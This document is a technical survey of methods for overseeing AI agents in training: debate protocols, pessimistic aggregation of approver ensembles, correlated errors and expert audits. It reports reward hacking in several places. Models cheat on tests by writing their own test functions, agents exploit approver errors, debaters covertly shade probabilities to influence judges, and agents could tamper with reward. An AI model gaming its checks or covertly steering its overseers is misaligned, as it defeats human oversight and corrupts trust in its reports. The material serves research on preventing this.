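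The same problem can arise with code. Suppose an agent rewrites how the shop's software handles money in 1,000 places. The critic has seen many such rewrites and is confident that this one loses payments somewhere, but can't say where. The defender presents 1,000 claims, one for each place, and invites the critic to choose one for the judge to check. Whichever one the critic chooses will probably be fine. A dishonest critic could express the same suspicion about a correct rewrite, so the judge risks approving a bad rewrite by trusting the defender or rejecting a good one by trusting the critic.

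Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident from long experience, yet unable to write out the reason in steps a layperson can check. Keeping each of the agent's steps small helps, since four lines of code need a shorter defence than 1,000 edits. But even a small change may need a long argument if its usefulness depends on all the work that remains.

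### Writing out the whole argument

The protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her complete argument first, in steps that a person could judge. Bob then points to one bad step, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can go through every step, so he no longer has to guess which branch contains the flaw.

If the complete argument has T steps, the theorem guarantees that the honest side can win with work roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. In a version of the theorem for proposed plans, Alice supplies a plan and a justification, and the debate establishes whether a person who carefully checked every step would accept them.

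The drawback is the length of the argument. For a code change, Alice would need documentation so complete that it already answers every plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short in a form an AI can judge but far too long to write out for humans.

When people's judgements vary, the theorem also needs a Lipschitz condition, which means that if the probability of each individual judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K × δ. When K is small, the final answer doesn't depend on getting thousands of judgements exactly right. The number of human judgements the debate needs grows with K². The theorem guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that chance.

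A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require the judge to sample a disputed judgement about 20 million times. Those constants are there to make the proof work, and the version that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras checked by computer uses different ones. The theorem shows how the required work grows with the size of the task, but it doesn't estimate how much work a real training run would need.

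The second debater may not always be necessary. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras used two competing debaters because the classic results on checking a single powerful prover don't hold for computations that consult human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient single-prover proofs to some of these computations.

### Making the critic give probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the branching tree but changes the critic's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues from that sub-claim, and human judgement settles the last round. Along the way, Alice earns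 rewards for correctly predicting inconsistencies between Bob's estimates from one round to the next.

Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she earns very little, and an argument whose flaw nobody can find no longer wins.

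The main theorem shows that an honest Alice who can answer all her sub-claims, and whose argument is *stable*, earns at least a certain minimum reward on average against any Bob. It also shows that for every strategy Alice could use, there is a Bob with not much more computing power than she has who limits her average reward roughly in proportion to how often her original answers are correct. Developers could therefore use Alice's average reward to tell whether training had worked.

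Stability means that if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose a conclusion rests on four tests of the payment import. If it needs all four to be sound, any one failure overturns it and ρ is 4. If any three are enough, it takes two failures and ρ is 2. Over five rounds, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ⁵, which is 1,024 when all four tests are needed and 32 when three are enough.

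For code, this favours changes backed by overlapping evidence. A claim such as "each of these 1,000 edits is correct" is fragile, because one failure overturns it. Several independent comparisons between the bank's totals and the shop's might give the same conclusion stable support. If Alice knows only a fragile argument for a good change, the protocol rejects the change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety. But an agent trained this way would lose approval for some good work, much as MONA would have missed AlphaGo's famous move.

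The theorem has gaps that matter for training. Its guarantee holds on average over many questions and may fail on a particular one. Having four sub-claims per round multiplies the computation Bob needs by 4,096, and having ten multiplies it by more than a billion. The proof only shows that a good enough Bob exists, and it constructs him by a procedure that already needs the right answers, so training would have to find him some other way. The paper's first version defined stability incorrectly, and a revision in July 2026 repaired the main theorem.

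### What a correct verdict leaves open

All these protocols rely on human judgement to settle the smallest claims. The doubly-efficient protocol allows people to disagree, but its designers left open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions. Two years later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* still listed systematic human error as a problem for future protocols. This is a serious gap for approval gaming, because training exploits errors that recur. If engineers reliably overrate a certain style of error handling, Alice gains by steering the debate towards claims about style, and no critic can win by pointing out a fault that the judge doesn't recognize.

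Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, identify a different problem that remains even when the verdict is correct. A debater can usually win in several ways, and may choose the true statements that also serve a hidden aim. They analyse the doubly-efficient protocol, where the judge accepts probabilities that are slightly off. One debater, Alice, can shade each number within that tolerance without hurting her chance of winning, and the information she passes to the judge this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Checking for persistent shading across rounds reduces the effect but requires more work from the judge. The researchers show that the opportunity exists but do not test whether trained debaters would use it.

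When an agent works through many steps with the same overseer, its hidden aim could be to influence later approvals. A defender might win today's debate with true remarks about how unreliable the shop's tests are, and so make the overseer more willing to accept a change that fails those tests tomorrow. Myopic training doesn't reward this, but a model could have acquired the aim elsewhere. A designer could use a fresh judge for every step, but each new judge would lack what the old one had learned about the project.

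## What theory says about combining approvers pessimistically

An approver ensemble needs a rule for combining its members' J scores for a step into a single number for training. The simplest rule is to take the mean. The usual reason, given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that averaging makes the trained agent less sensitive to errors peculiar to any one model. Pessimistic rules also lower the score when the approvers disagree.

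### Four rules on one example

Three approvers score two repairs of the payment import. The misleading change, which discards the conversion error, gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, because only the third approver notices the lost payments. An honest repair gets 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. In the table, m is the mean, s² is the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and s is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

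| Rule | Formula | Misleading change | Honest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Minimum, or worst case | lowest score | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the variance | m − λs², with λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | m − cs, with c = 1 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

The means are equal, so training on the mean gives the agent no reason to prefer the honest repair. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how an agent that maximizes the mean quickly finds responses that fool some approvers but not all. All three pessimistic rules favour the honest repair.

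The two penalties behave differently when the scale changes. If the approvers scored out of 100 instead of 1, the standard deviation would grow a hundredfold along with the scores, but the variance would grow ten-thousandfold, so the variance penalty would need a smaller λ. On a scale from 0 to 1, variances are small, so λ = 1 makes the variance penalty mild.

If the third approver had also missed the lost payments and given 0.8, the misleading change would have won under every rule in the table.

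### One formula behind three of the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance rule from a single formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the approvers' scores with a gloomier distribution but pays a price for departing from them. The adversary picks the distribution Q that minimizes

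average score under Q + β × KL(Q, p)

where p is the distribution of the approvers' actual scores, KL is a standard measure of how far Q departs from p, and β sets the price. The best choice for the adversary is to multiply the weight on each score r by e^(−r/β), which shifts weight towards the low scores. The minimum then works out as

pessimistic score = −β log(average of e^(−r/β))

with the average taken over the approvers. If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives exactly m − s²/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

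With β = 0.1, the adversary puts 99% of the weight on the third approver's score for the misleading change. The change then scores 0.41, compared with 0.65 for the honest repair. The variance rule gives 0.32 for the misleading change and 0.66 for the honest repair. It is only an approximation here because the three scores aren't normally distributed. The approximation fails at β = 0.05, where it gives the misleading change −0.02 even though no approver scored it below 0.3. The exact formula gives 0.35.

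Choosing a rule therefore means making an assumption about how wrong the approvers might be. The mean ignores their uncertainty, while the minimum suits a case where they could be wrong by almost any amount.

The parameter β sets how pessimistic the formula is. Developers usually penalize a language model during training for drifting from its original behaviour, and Hahami and colleagues propose setting β to the strength of that penalty, though the two need not be equal. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens as the penalty weakens. If β is the penalty's strength, ideal training multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(score/β), up to a common factor. When approvers overrate a step by 0.4, the odds of the model choosing it over a correctly scored step rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7 if β is 0.2, and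 e⁴ ≈ 55 if β is 0.1. It therefore makes sense to use more pessimism when the penalty is weaker.

With few approvers, all such rules rely on a poor estimate of the spread. For five approvers with normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true variance. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because finer features of the distribution are even harder to estimate. They also warn that disagreement is useful only if it tracks real uncertainty. Reward models often learn from comparisons that record only which option the rater preferred, so a rater who was 51% sure and one who was 99% sure leave the same label.

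### Why overrating does more harm than underrating

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, give a more basic reason for lowering doubtful scores. They prove a bound on what a decision-maker loses by choosing the action with the highest score. In simplified form, the loss is at most

(value of the best action − highest score) + largest overrating of any action.

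For the three invoice repairs discussed earlier, this is (0.8 − 0.7) + 0.4 = 0.5, which is what the overseer lost by choosing a repair worth 0.3 when one worth 0.8 was available. The bracket stays small as long as one good action gets a roughly accurate score, but the last term stays small only if no action is badly overrated, which is much harder to ensure when an agent can propose thousands of actions.

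Their example has 1,000 actions. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and each of the others gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01. The decision-maker has a record of 10,000 trials of the first action and one trial of each of the others. Almost certainly, at least one of the 999 bad actions gave a reward in its only trial. Its average is then 1, which is higher than the first action's average of about 0.99, so a decision-maker who picks the action with the highest average chooses a bad one nearly every time.

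A pessimist subtracts a margin that shrinks as the evidence grows. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which an action's score is its average minus c/√n, where n is the number of trials. For 1,000 actions and a 5% tolerance for error, c is about 4.45. The good action then scores 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95, and the lucky action scores 1 − 4.45 = −3.45.

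The standard-deviation rule for approvers has the same form as this rule, but it uses disagreement between approvers instead of the number of trials. Disagreement is a weaker basis, because five opinions about a step aren't five observations of how it turns out. Buckman and colleagues note that measuring uncertainty with ensembles lacks a good theoretical motivation. They also point out that pessimism, like Smith and Winkler's correction, has no effect unless it varies between actions.

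### The ceiling that correlated errors set

Averaging works well if the approvers' errors are independent. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when a developer trains against the average of n reward models, the result approaches what a perfect reward would give. Their bound on the gap shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as many models would halve it. The theorem assumes that the models are independent draws whose errors average out to zero on every response. If all the models learned from people who like short code changes, their average would converge on those people's opinion instead of the perfect reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic bias to future work.

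Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what happens when errors are correlated. Let each approver's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two approvers. The variance of the mean error is the sum of all J² variances and covariances, divided by J². J of these terms are variances, each equal to σ², and the other J(J − 1) are covariances that average ρσ². This gives

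Var(mean error) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The first term vanishes as J grows, and the second approaches ρσ². The table gives the variance as a multiple of σ².

| Approvers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.901 |

With ρ = 0.5, the average of five approvers' scores has a variance of 0.6σ², so they are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) = 5/3, or about 1.67, independent approvers. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and the variance never falls below 0.5σ² however many are added. Reducing ρ therefore helps more than adding a sixth approver. Giving the approvers different material might reduce ρ. Letting them all read the same debate could raise it, because one persuasive falsehood may then mislead the whole panel.

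### How much error a search can find

Variance describes a typical step, but training looks for steps with exceptional scores. Afrin and Shihab model this as a search in which the agent draws K candidates and keeps the one with the highest mean score. They assume that the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. The chosen candidate's score is then too high by at most

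√(2v log K)

on average, where v is the variance of the mean error (or, if the errors aren't normal, a somewhat larger stand-in for it). The logarithm is the natural one. Any error that raises all candidates equally comes on top, but it can't affect which one wins.

To prove the bound, let z be a candidate's error. Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, e^(tz) averages at most e^(t²v/2) for any positive t. The exponential for the largest of K errors can't exceed the sum of all K exponentials, so it averages at most K × e^(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/t + tv/2. This is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound.

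With σ = 1, it comes to the following.

| Candidates searched | One approver | Five approvers, ρ = 0.5 | Five independent approvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

The bound keeps rising with more search, though slowly. Even an unlimited number of approvers with ρ = 0.5 only delays the rise. Their bound at 10,000 candidates equals that of a single approver at 100. Five independent approvers reach the same bound at ten billion candidates.

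The figures in the table are upper bounds, and the actual overstatement can be much lower. For thirty equally good options and one approver, the formula gives 2.6, but the true average is about two. The loss in real quality compared with the best candidate in the search is at most twice the table's figure.

The bound is harder to apply to RL because it assumes that errors average out over the candidates, whereas an agent in training reacts to earlier scores and moves towards whatever the approvers overrate. Afrin and Shihab extend their result to searches that adapt like this, provided that the errors stay as well behaved after each adjustment as before. They say that full training can break this condition, so the table may be optimistic for an agent that has trained against the same five approvers for weeks.

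### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

It is tempting to think that disagreement measures how far the mean can be trusted. Afrin and Shihab show that it measures something else. If no approver is systematically harsher than the others, the average disagreement (the variance between the approvers' scores) is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

For five approvers with ρ = 0.5, this disagreement is 0.4σ². The variance of their mean error was 0.6σ², and the two always add up to σ². Disagreement therefore measures only the part of the error that averaging already cancels. As ρ rises, the approvers agree more while their mean becomes less accurate.

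A penalty for disagreement helps if the steps that split the approvers also tend to be steps that the mean overrates. That is plausible for deliberate tricks. Two approvers fell for the discarded error and one saw through it, so the split was evidence of a trick. The penalty wouldn't help if errors followed a bell curve with the same variance and correlation for every step, because the disagreement about a step would then carry no information about the error in its mean.

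No rule can recover a fully shared error from the scores. The proof compares two possible worlds. The second is the same as the first, except that an amount h is added to each step's true value and subtracted from every approver's error on that step. This amount can differ from step to step, as long as it averages zero over the candidates. Each score is the sum of value and error, so the scores are the same in both worlds.

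Suppose five approvers all give the discarded error 0.7. Its true value could be 0.7, in which case nobody made a mistake, or 0.3, in which case all five overrated it by 0.4. The scores are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the scores, including their mean, minimum or disagreement, can tell the two cases apart.

Telling them apart requires either information from outside the panel, such as an exact test or an expert's verdict, or an assumption about how the errors arise. If a single outside score contains random error, all the approvers look wrong in the same direction whenever the score is wrong, and a developer would overestimate their shared error. Using two outside sources with independent errors avoids this, but two related language models are unlikely to have independent errors.

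The proof covers rules that use only scores, but a rule can also use the step itself. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) subtract a penalty for unfamiliar responses from the score. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of typical responses, and treat a large prediction error as a sign of an unusual response. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that this selects better responses than picking the highest score, by a margin that grows at least on the order of √(log N) with N candidates. They acknowledge that the proof needs rather strong assumptions. The method could lower the score of an unusual step that every approver rates highly. It would do little about a shared preference for short code changes, because short changes are not unusual.

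### Good steps that caution rejects

Suppose a third repair of the payment import uses a well-designed library that one of the approvers doesn't know. The approvers give it 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. They all give 0.5 to a timid repair that skips the bad row and logs it. The means are 0.7 and 0.5, and we assume both are right. The standard-deviation rule gives 0.48 and 0.5, and the minimum gives 0.4 and 0.5. Under either rule, the agent learns the timid repair, even though the other one is better.

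The pattern of scores is nearly the same as for the misleading change. The scores alone don't show whether an approver has spotted a trick or doesn't understand the step, so a pessimistic rule lowers the approval in both cases. MONA already loses good steps that the overseer doesn't understand. With an ensemble and the minimum rule, it loses a good step if *any* approver doesn't understand it.

Xiao and colleagues show that the case for pessimism is less clear than the example with 1,000 actions suggests. They compare decision-makers who subtract the margin for uncertainty, ignore it, or add it. All three have the same worst-case guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor. When the record covers only bad actions, an optimist would do well, but a pessimist does badly because it picks a familiar bad action over an unfamiliar good one.

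They still find reasons to favour pessimism. Pessimism needs plenty of data on only one good action, whereas optimism needs enough data on the bad actions to rule them out. If five of ten actions were chosen at random to have plenty of data, the bound on loss would be lower for pessimism than for optimism at least 99.6% of the time. But what approvers are familiar with isn't random, because they learn from ratings of past work. As an agent improves, more of its best steps may look unlike anything in that record.

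How much pessimism hurts performance therefore depends on how strong the penalty is and where it is applied. Buckman and colleagues' analysis finds that the best level is generally somewhere between none and the maximum. Yu and colleagues object to methods that uniformly keep the agent close to its usual behaviour, because these also block better responses that are only slightly unfamiliar. *Pessimism's Paradox* argues that too much conservatism while an agent trains on stored data can increase reward hacking once it starts training on fresh responses. That paper is about the training method, so its argument applies to cautious approvers only by analogy.

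### Pessimism about the whole world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives the strongest theoretical version of the idea. Its agent considers a huge set of hypotheses about how the world works and what earns reward, rather than consulting a handful of approvers. It assigns each hypothesis a probability and updates it as it learns. A 95% pessimistic agent takes the most probable hypotheses until they cover 95% of its belief. It rates each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of them, then picks the plan with the highest rating.

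Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who may be a human. At each step the agent samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If that estimate exceeds the agent's pessimistic estimate of its own performance by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

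The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. If a program can recognize such an event within set computing limits, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses a hypothetical world that behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens, then gives zero reward forever. Since the event has never happened, every observation fits both worlds equally well, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the hypothetical world stays among those it considers. Any plan that triggers the event immediately then has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

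The required pessimism can be extreme. If p is the level of pessimism and w is the agent's initial probability for the twin, the chance of failure is at most (1 − p)/w. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee against failure needs p = 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter expect a long period under the mentor's control to reduce the pessimism needed, because it would raise the agent's probability for both the true world and the twin.

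They also sketch how such an agent might treat attempts to manipulate its reward. Its past experience fits both the hypothesis that reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard and the hypothesis that reward is how satisfied the operators are. Seizing the keyboard looks excellent under the first hypothesis but terrible under the second, so the worst case for that action is terrible. They present this as an informal argument that needs more rigour.

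This agent can't be run in practice, because the calculation is intractable for any rich set of hypotheses. It is guaranteed to match the mentor eventually, but with no bound on how long that takes. It also plans for long-term reward, which MONA is designed to avoid. A panel of approvers, however, lacks the agent's broad set of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter assume that this set contains the true world, and it is rich enough to include a twin of that world for every disaster in the class they consider. Taking the minimum over five approvers is similarly pessimistic, but it protects only against faults that at least one of them can recognize. If all five learned from similar ratings, there may be no approver on the panel that can recognize when a well-liked step is harmful.

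## How much occasional expert review can correct

When every approver overrates a harmful step, only a check from outside the panel can reveal the error. An engineer who knows the payment import can audit steps, but has time for only a small share of them. Suppose the approvers give 0.9 to the change that discards payments and 0.7 to a genuine repair, while the engineer would give 0.2 and 0.7. Developers can replace the reward for the audited step with the engineer's score, use that score to correct the approval scores statistically, or retrain the approval model on it.

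### Replacing the reward

If the engineer audits a share q of all steps, the misleading change earns on average

0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.9 − 0.7q.

The honest repair earns 0.7 with or without an audit, so it has the higher expected reward only when the audit probability q exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. Auditing that share of 100,000 scored steps, at 20 minutes per review, would take about 9,500 hours, more than four and a half years of one engineer's work.

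A penalty makes each audit a stronger deterrent. If a step that the engineer condemns also loses 5 points, the misleading change earns −4.8 when an audit catches it. The threshold audit rate then falls to 0.2/5.7, or about 3.5%, and auditing at that rate takes about 1,170 hours.

Both figures apply only if the agent can find the honest repair. If it can't, its honest option is to report failure, which the approvers might score at 0.4. The threshold then rises to 71% without the penalty and about 9% with it.

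Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, where they tested audits during training with a strict automatic check in place of the expert. They trained small language models on programming problems and arithmetic puzzles. The models could cheat on the basic test that set the reward, for instance by supplying a test function of their own, and at the start they did so in about a quarter of their answers. On the programming problems, a pass earned 3.5, a failure 0.5, and a cheat that the strict check caught −2.5. When the researchers audited a random third of the passing answers, cheating rose to between 46% and 56% of answers by the end, about the same as with no audits (53%). By the threshold arithmetic, a cheat earned roughly 3.5 − 0.33 × 6 = 1.5 on average, less than a correct solution but more than an honest failure, which may explain the rise.

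Simply replacing the reward did not reliably stop the cheating, even when the strict check covered every passing answer. Cheats then earned the same 0.5 as failures, and cheating ended at 21%, 1% and 8% in three runs. The training algorithm compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If every passing answer to a problem was a cheat, all the rewards were equal, so training on that problem neither encouraged nor discouraged cheating. With the penalty and full coverage, cheating disappeared.

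### A correction that is right on average

Developers can also make the average reward equal the expert's score at any audit rate p. Steps without an audit keep their approval, and audited steps earn

approver + (expert − approver)/p.

The difference between the expert's score and the approver's is added to the reward only when there is an audit, which happens with probability p, and dividing the difference by p makes up for the times there is no audit. At p = 5%, the misleading change earns 0.9 without an audit and 0.9 − 0.7/0.05 = −13.1 with one, for an average of 0.2. The honest repair always earns 0.7. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the same weighting to estimate how adjusting a model would change its rate of reward hacking, and proves that the estimate is unbiased if audits make no mistakes and every accepted response has some chance of being audited.

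The drawback is that the corrected reward is noisy. Its variance is (expert − approver)² × (1 − p)/p, which for the misleading change at p = 5% is 0.49 × 19 ≈ 9.3. The standard deviation is about 3, six times the difference of 0.5 that training has to detect. The last column of the table shows how many times the agent must propose the misleading change before the standard error of the change's average reward falls to 0.25, half of that difference.

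| Audit rate | Reward when audited | Variance | Proposals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 0.49 | 8 |
| 20% | −2.6 | 1.96 | 31 |
| 5% | −13.1 | 9.31 | 149 |
| 1% | −69.1 | 48.5 | 776 |

Every row comes to four to eight audits of the misleading change. A low audit rate therefore saves little expert time per trick and mainly delays the correction, while the agent keeps practising the trick. If ten copies of the change appear in one training batch at p = 5%, the engineer has a 60% chance of seeing none of them, in which case the update reinforces all ten.

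Li and colleagues measured the effect of this noise. On the arithmetic puzzles, auditing 28% of passing answers and applying the correction brought cheating below 1%. But the trained models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than models trained with the researchers' best audit rule, which used a fixed penalty. A related correction applied to whole groups of answers lost 8 to 11.5 points. Full audits, which the second correction imitates on average, stayed within about two points of the best rule. They conclude that the loss came from the correction's randomness and the way it spread the audits, though they could not tell which part of the randomness was responsible.

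Many training algorithms divide rewards by their spread within a group of answers. This can also make the correction wrong on average, because one huge negative reward inflates the spread. In a group with four cheats and four honest failures, scaling changes a caught cheat's reward from −5.94 to −2.42. The three uncaught cheats get +0.59 each, and the honest failures only +0.17 each. Averaged over all possible audit outcomes, training pushed very slightly *towards* the cheats. In a run with this scaling, cheating levelled off at 19%.

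### Choosing which steps to review

Random audits waste most of the engineer's time on honest steps. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 steps are misleading and the engineer can review 5,000. A random sample would include about 100 of the misleading steps. Suppose instead that an alarm flags 60% of misleading steps and 10% of honest ones (both rates are invented). It would flag 1,200 + 9,800 = 11,000 steps, and a random 5,000 of those would include about 545 misleading ones. Each flagged misleading step would then have a 45% chance of review, which is enough to make honesty the better strategy without any penalty.

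The other 800 misleading steps set off no alarm and never reach the engineer, so training moves the agent towards them. The statistical correction can't help, because their audit probability is zero. Developers could reserve 1,000 reviews for random steps, but a misleading step that sets off no alarm would still have only a 1% chance of review. Deterring it would take a penalty of more than 19, or a correction with the variance shown in the last row of the table.

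Disagreement between approvers is easy to check, but it can't reveal a mistake they all make, as Afrin and Shihab proved. It can also fail to identify ordinary mistakes. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. From each random batch of 16 comparisons, their system picked one for human labelling, up to a total of 4,096. Picking the comparison on which the ensemble disagreed most gave no better accuracy than picking at random. Two other methods, including picking the comparison the model was least sure about, also did no better than random.

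To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with those of a model trained on all the data, so they could measure each error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, even with 42 models in the ensemble, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect that the models were too similar because they all started as copies of one language model. They tested only summarization, and other tasks might suit the method better. Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that choosing by disagreement helped in about three quarters of their simulated robotics and Atari tasks.

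Later work with newer language models has also found no reliable benefit from selecting by uncertainty. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random choice with a method that picks the prompts on which a model's answers are least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated difference in reward. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method gave no consistent advantage, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Training that model on random pairs lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 points, with large differences between runs, while the method left the score almost unchanged.

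*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that training on pairs of answers with a large predicted gap in quality works clearly better than training on random pairs, while training on the most uncertain pairs works worse. The system chose pairs from answers by 30 language models, and another language model supplied the labels. Large-gap pairs raised the average benchmark score by 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.046 for random pairs and 0.016 for the most uncertain ones. Between 5,000 and 10,000 large-gap pairs worked better than 60,000 random ones. Clear contrasts evidently make good training data, but they aren't necessarily good places to look for misleading steps, since an audit changes a reward only where the expert disagrees with the approvers.

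Li and colleagues' best rule instead chooses what to audit by how much an undetected cheat would gain. In a group of 16 attempts at one problem, a single passing answer gets a scaled score of 3.75, while each of 12 passing answers gets 0.56. A cheat that is the only passing answer therefore influences training far more than one among many, so the rule audits the groups with the fewest passing answers first. With the same penalty and one-third budget at which random audits had failed, it brought cheating on the programming problems to nearly zero within about ten updates in all three runs. It also used about half as many audits, because the budget was a share of passing answers and fewer answers passed once cheating had fallen. A 20% budget also worked, but with a 10% budget, cheating stayed at 40% and 45% in two runs.

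For approval scores, the equivalent might be to review any step that the approvers score far above the other candidates for the same situation. This could catch the misleading change even if all the approvers rated it highly. But Li and colleagues tested only pass/fail checks on answers, using models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and their strict check was reliable and easy to run.

Another option, which neither they nor Gleave and Irving tried, is to have the engineer review a step when a critic objects to it. A critic may find a fault that all the approvers miss, and its objection could shorten the engineer's review. This is useful only if the critic objects less often, or less seriously, to good steps than to bad ones.

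### Retraining the approver

Adding the engineer's score to the approval model's training data can also lower the approval of similar changes that nobody reviewed. In the example, the agent scores higher by being honest once retraining lowers the misleading change's approval from 0.9 to below 0.7, 29% of the way to the engineer's score. It's hard to predict how far a few scores will move the model, or what it will learn from them. It might learn that discarding payments is bad, or learn to give lower approval to all code that handles errors.

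The agent will also change in response, so one round of retraining is not enough. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round they collected labels on the latest agent's answers, retrained the reward model and trained an agent against it. A larger reward model replaced the human labellers and defined the true reward. In the first round, long training drove the true reward below zero because the agent exploited errors in the learned reward. The gap between the learned and true rewards narrowed over the rounds, but the gains levelled off after about three, and some exploitation remained after the fourth.

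The best results came from keeping the labels from every round and restarting the agent from its original state each time. An agent that continued from its previous state exploited the reward model again in the second round and did not recover. For step-level approval, this suggests that developers who discover a trick should retrain the approver and then return to a version of the agent from before it learned the trick. However, an engineer could not match the simulated labeller, which labelled answers to 1,000 prompts per round and was by definition never wrong.

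### When the expert is wrong or short of time

The expert's random errors average out, but the correction magnifies them first. If the engineer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 around the right value, these errors add 0.04/p to the reward's variance, or 0.8 at p = 5%, so even the honest repair gets a noisy reward. The experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) are somewhat reassuring, because they fit the prediction that noise in an otherwise informative check mainly affects how fast a model learns. The paper also notes that when the checker is itself a model, its errors are neither uniform nor independent.

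False alarms matter more when condemned repairs are penalized. Suppose the engineer wrongly condemns an honest but unusual repair in 20% of reviews, and the repair then earns −4.8. At a 5% audit rate, its average reward falls from 0.7 to 0.645, below the 0.65 that a timid repair always earns. Developers could require a second engineer to confirm a condemnation before the penalty applies. If the two engineers' errors were independent, false condemnations would fall to 4% and the unusual repair would earn about 0.69.

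*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) cites a set of mathematics problems in which more than 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker marked wrong were right. The paper corrects for verifier errors statistically, which is simple if their rates are known. For example, if reviewers reject 20% of good steps and accept 30% of bad ones, counting each acceptance as 1.4 and each rejection as −0.6 gives good steps an average score of 1 and bad steps an average of 0. This correction is weak against approval gaming because the 30% is an average over many kinds of bad step, and an agent in training will tend towards the kinds that reviewers accept most often.

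Even an expert will misjudge some steps. If a change is subtle enough that the engineer gives it 0.8 when it deserves 0.2, training rewards it more than the honest repair, even if the engineer audits every step. Retraining the approval model would then teach it the engineer's mistake. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for their strict check, since the agent would tend toward errors that the check misses.

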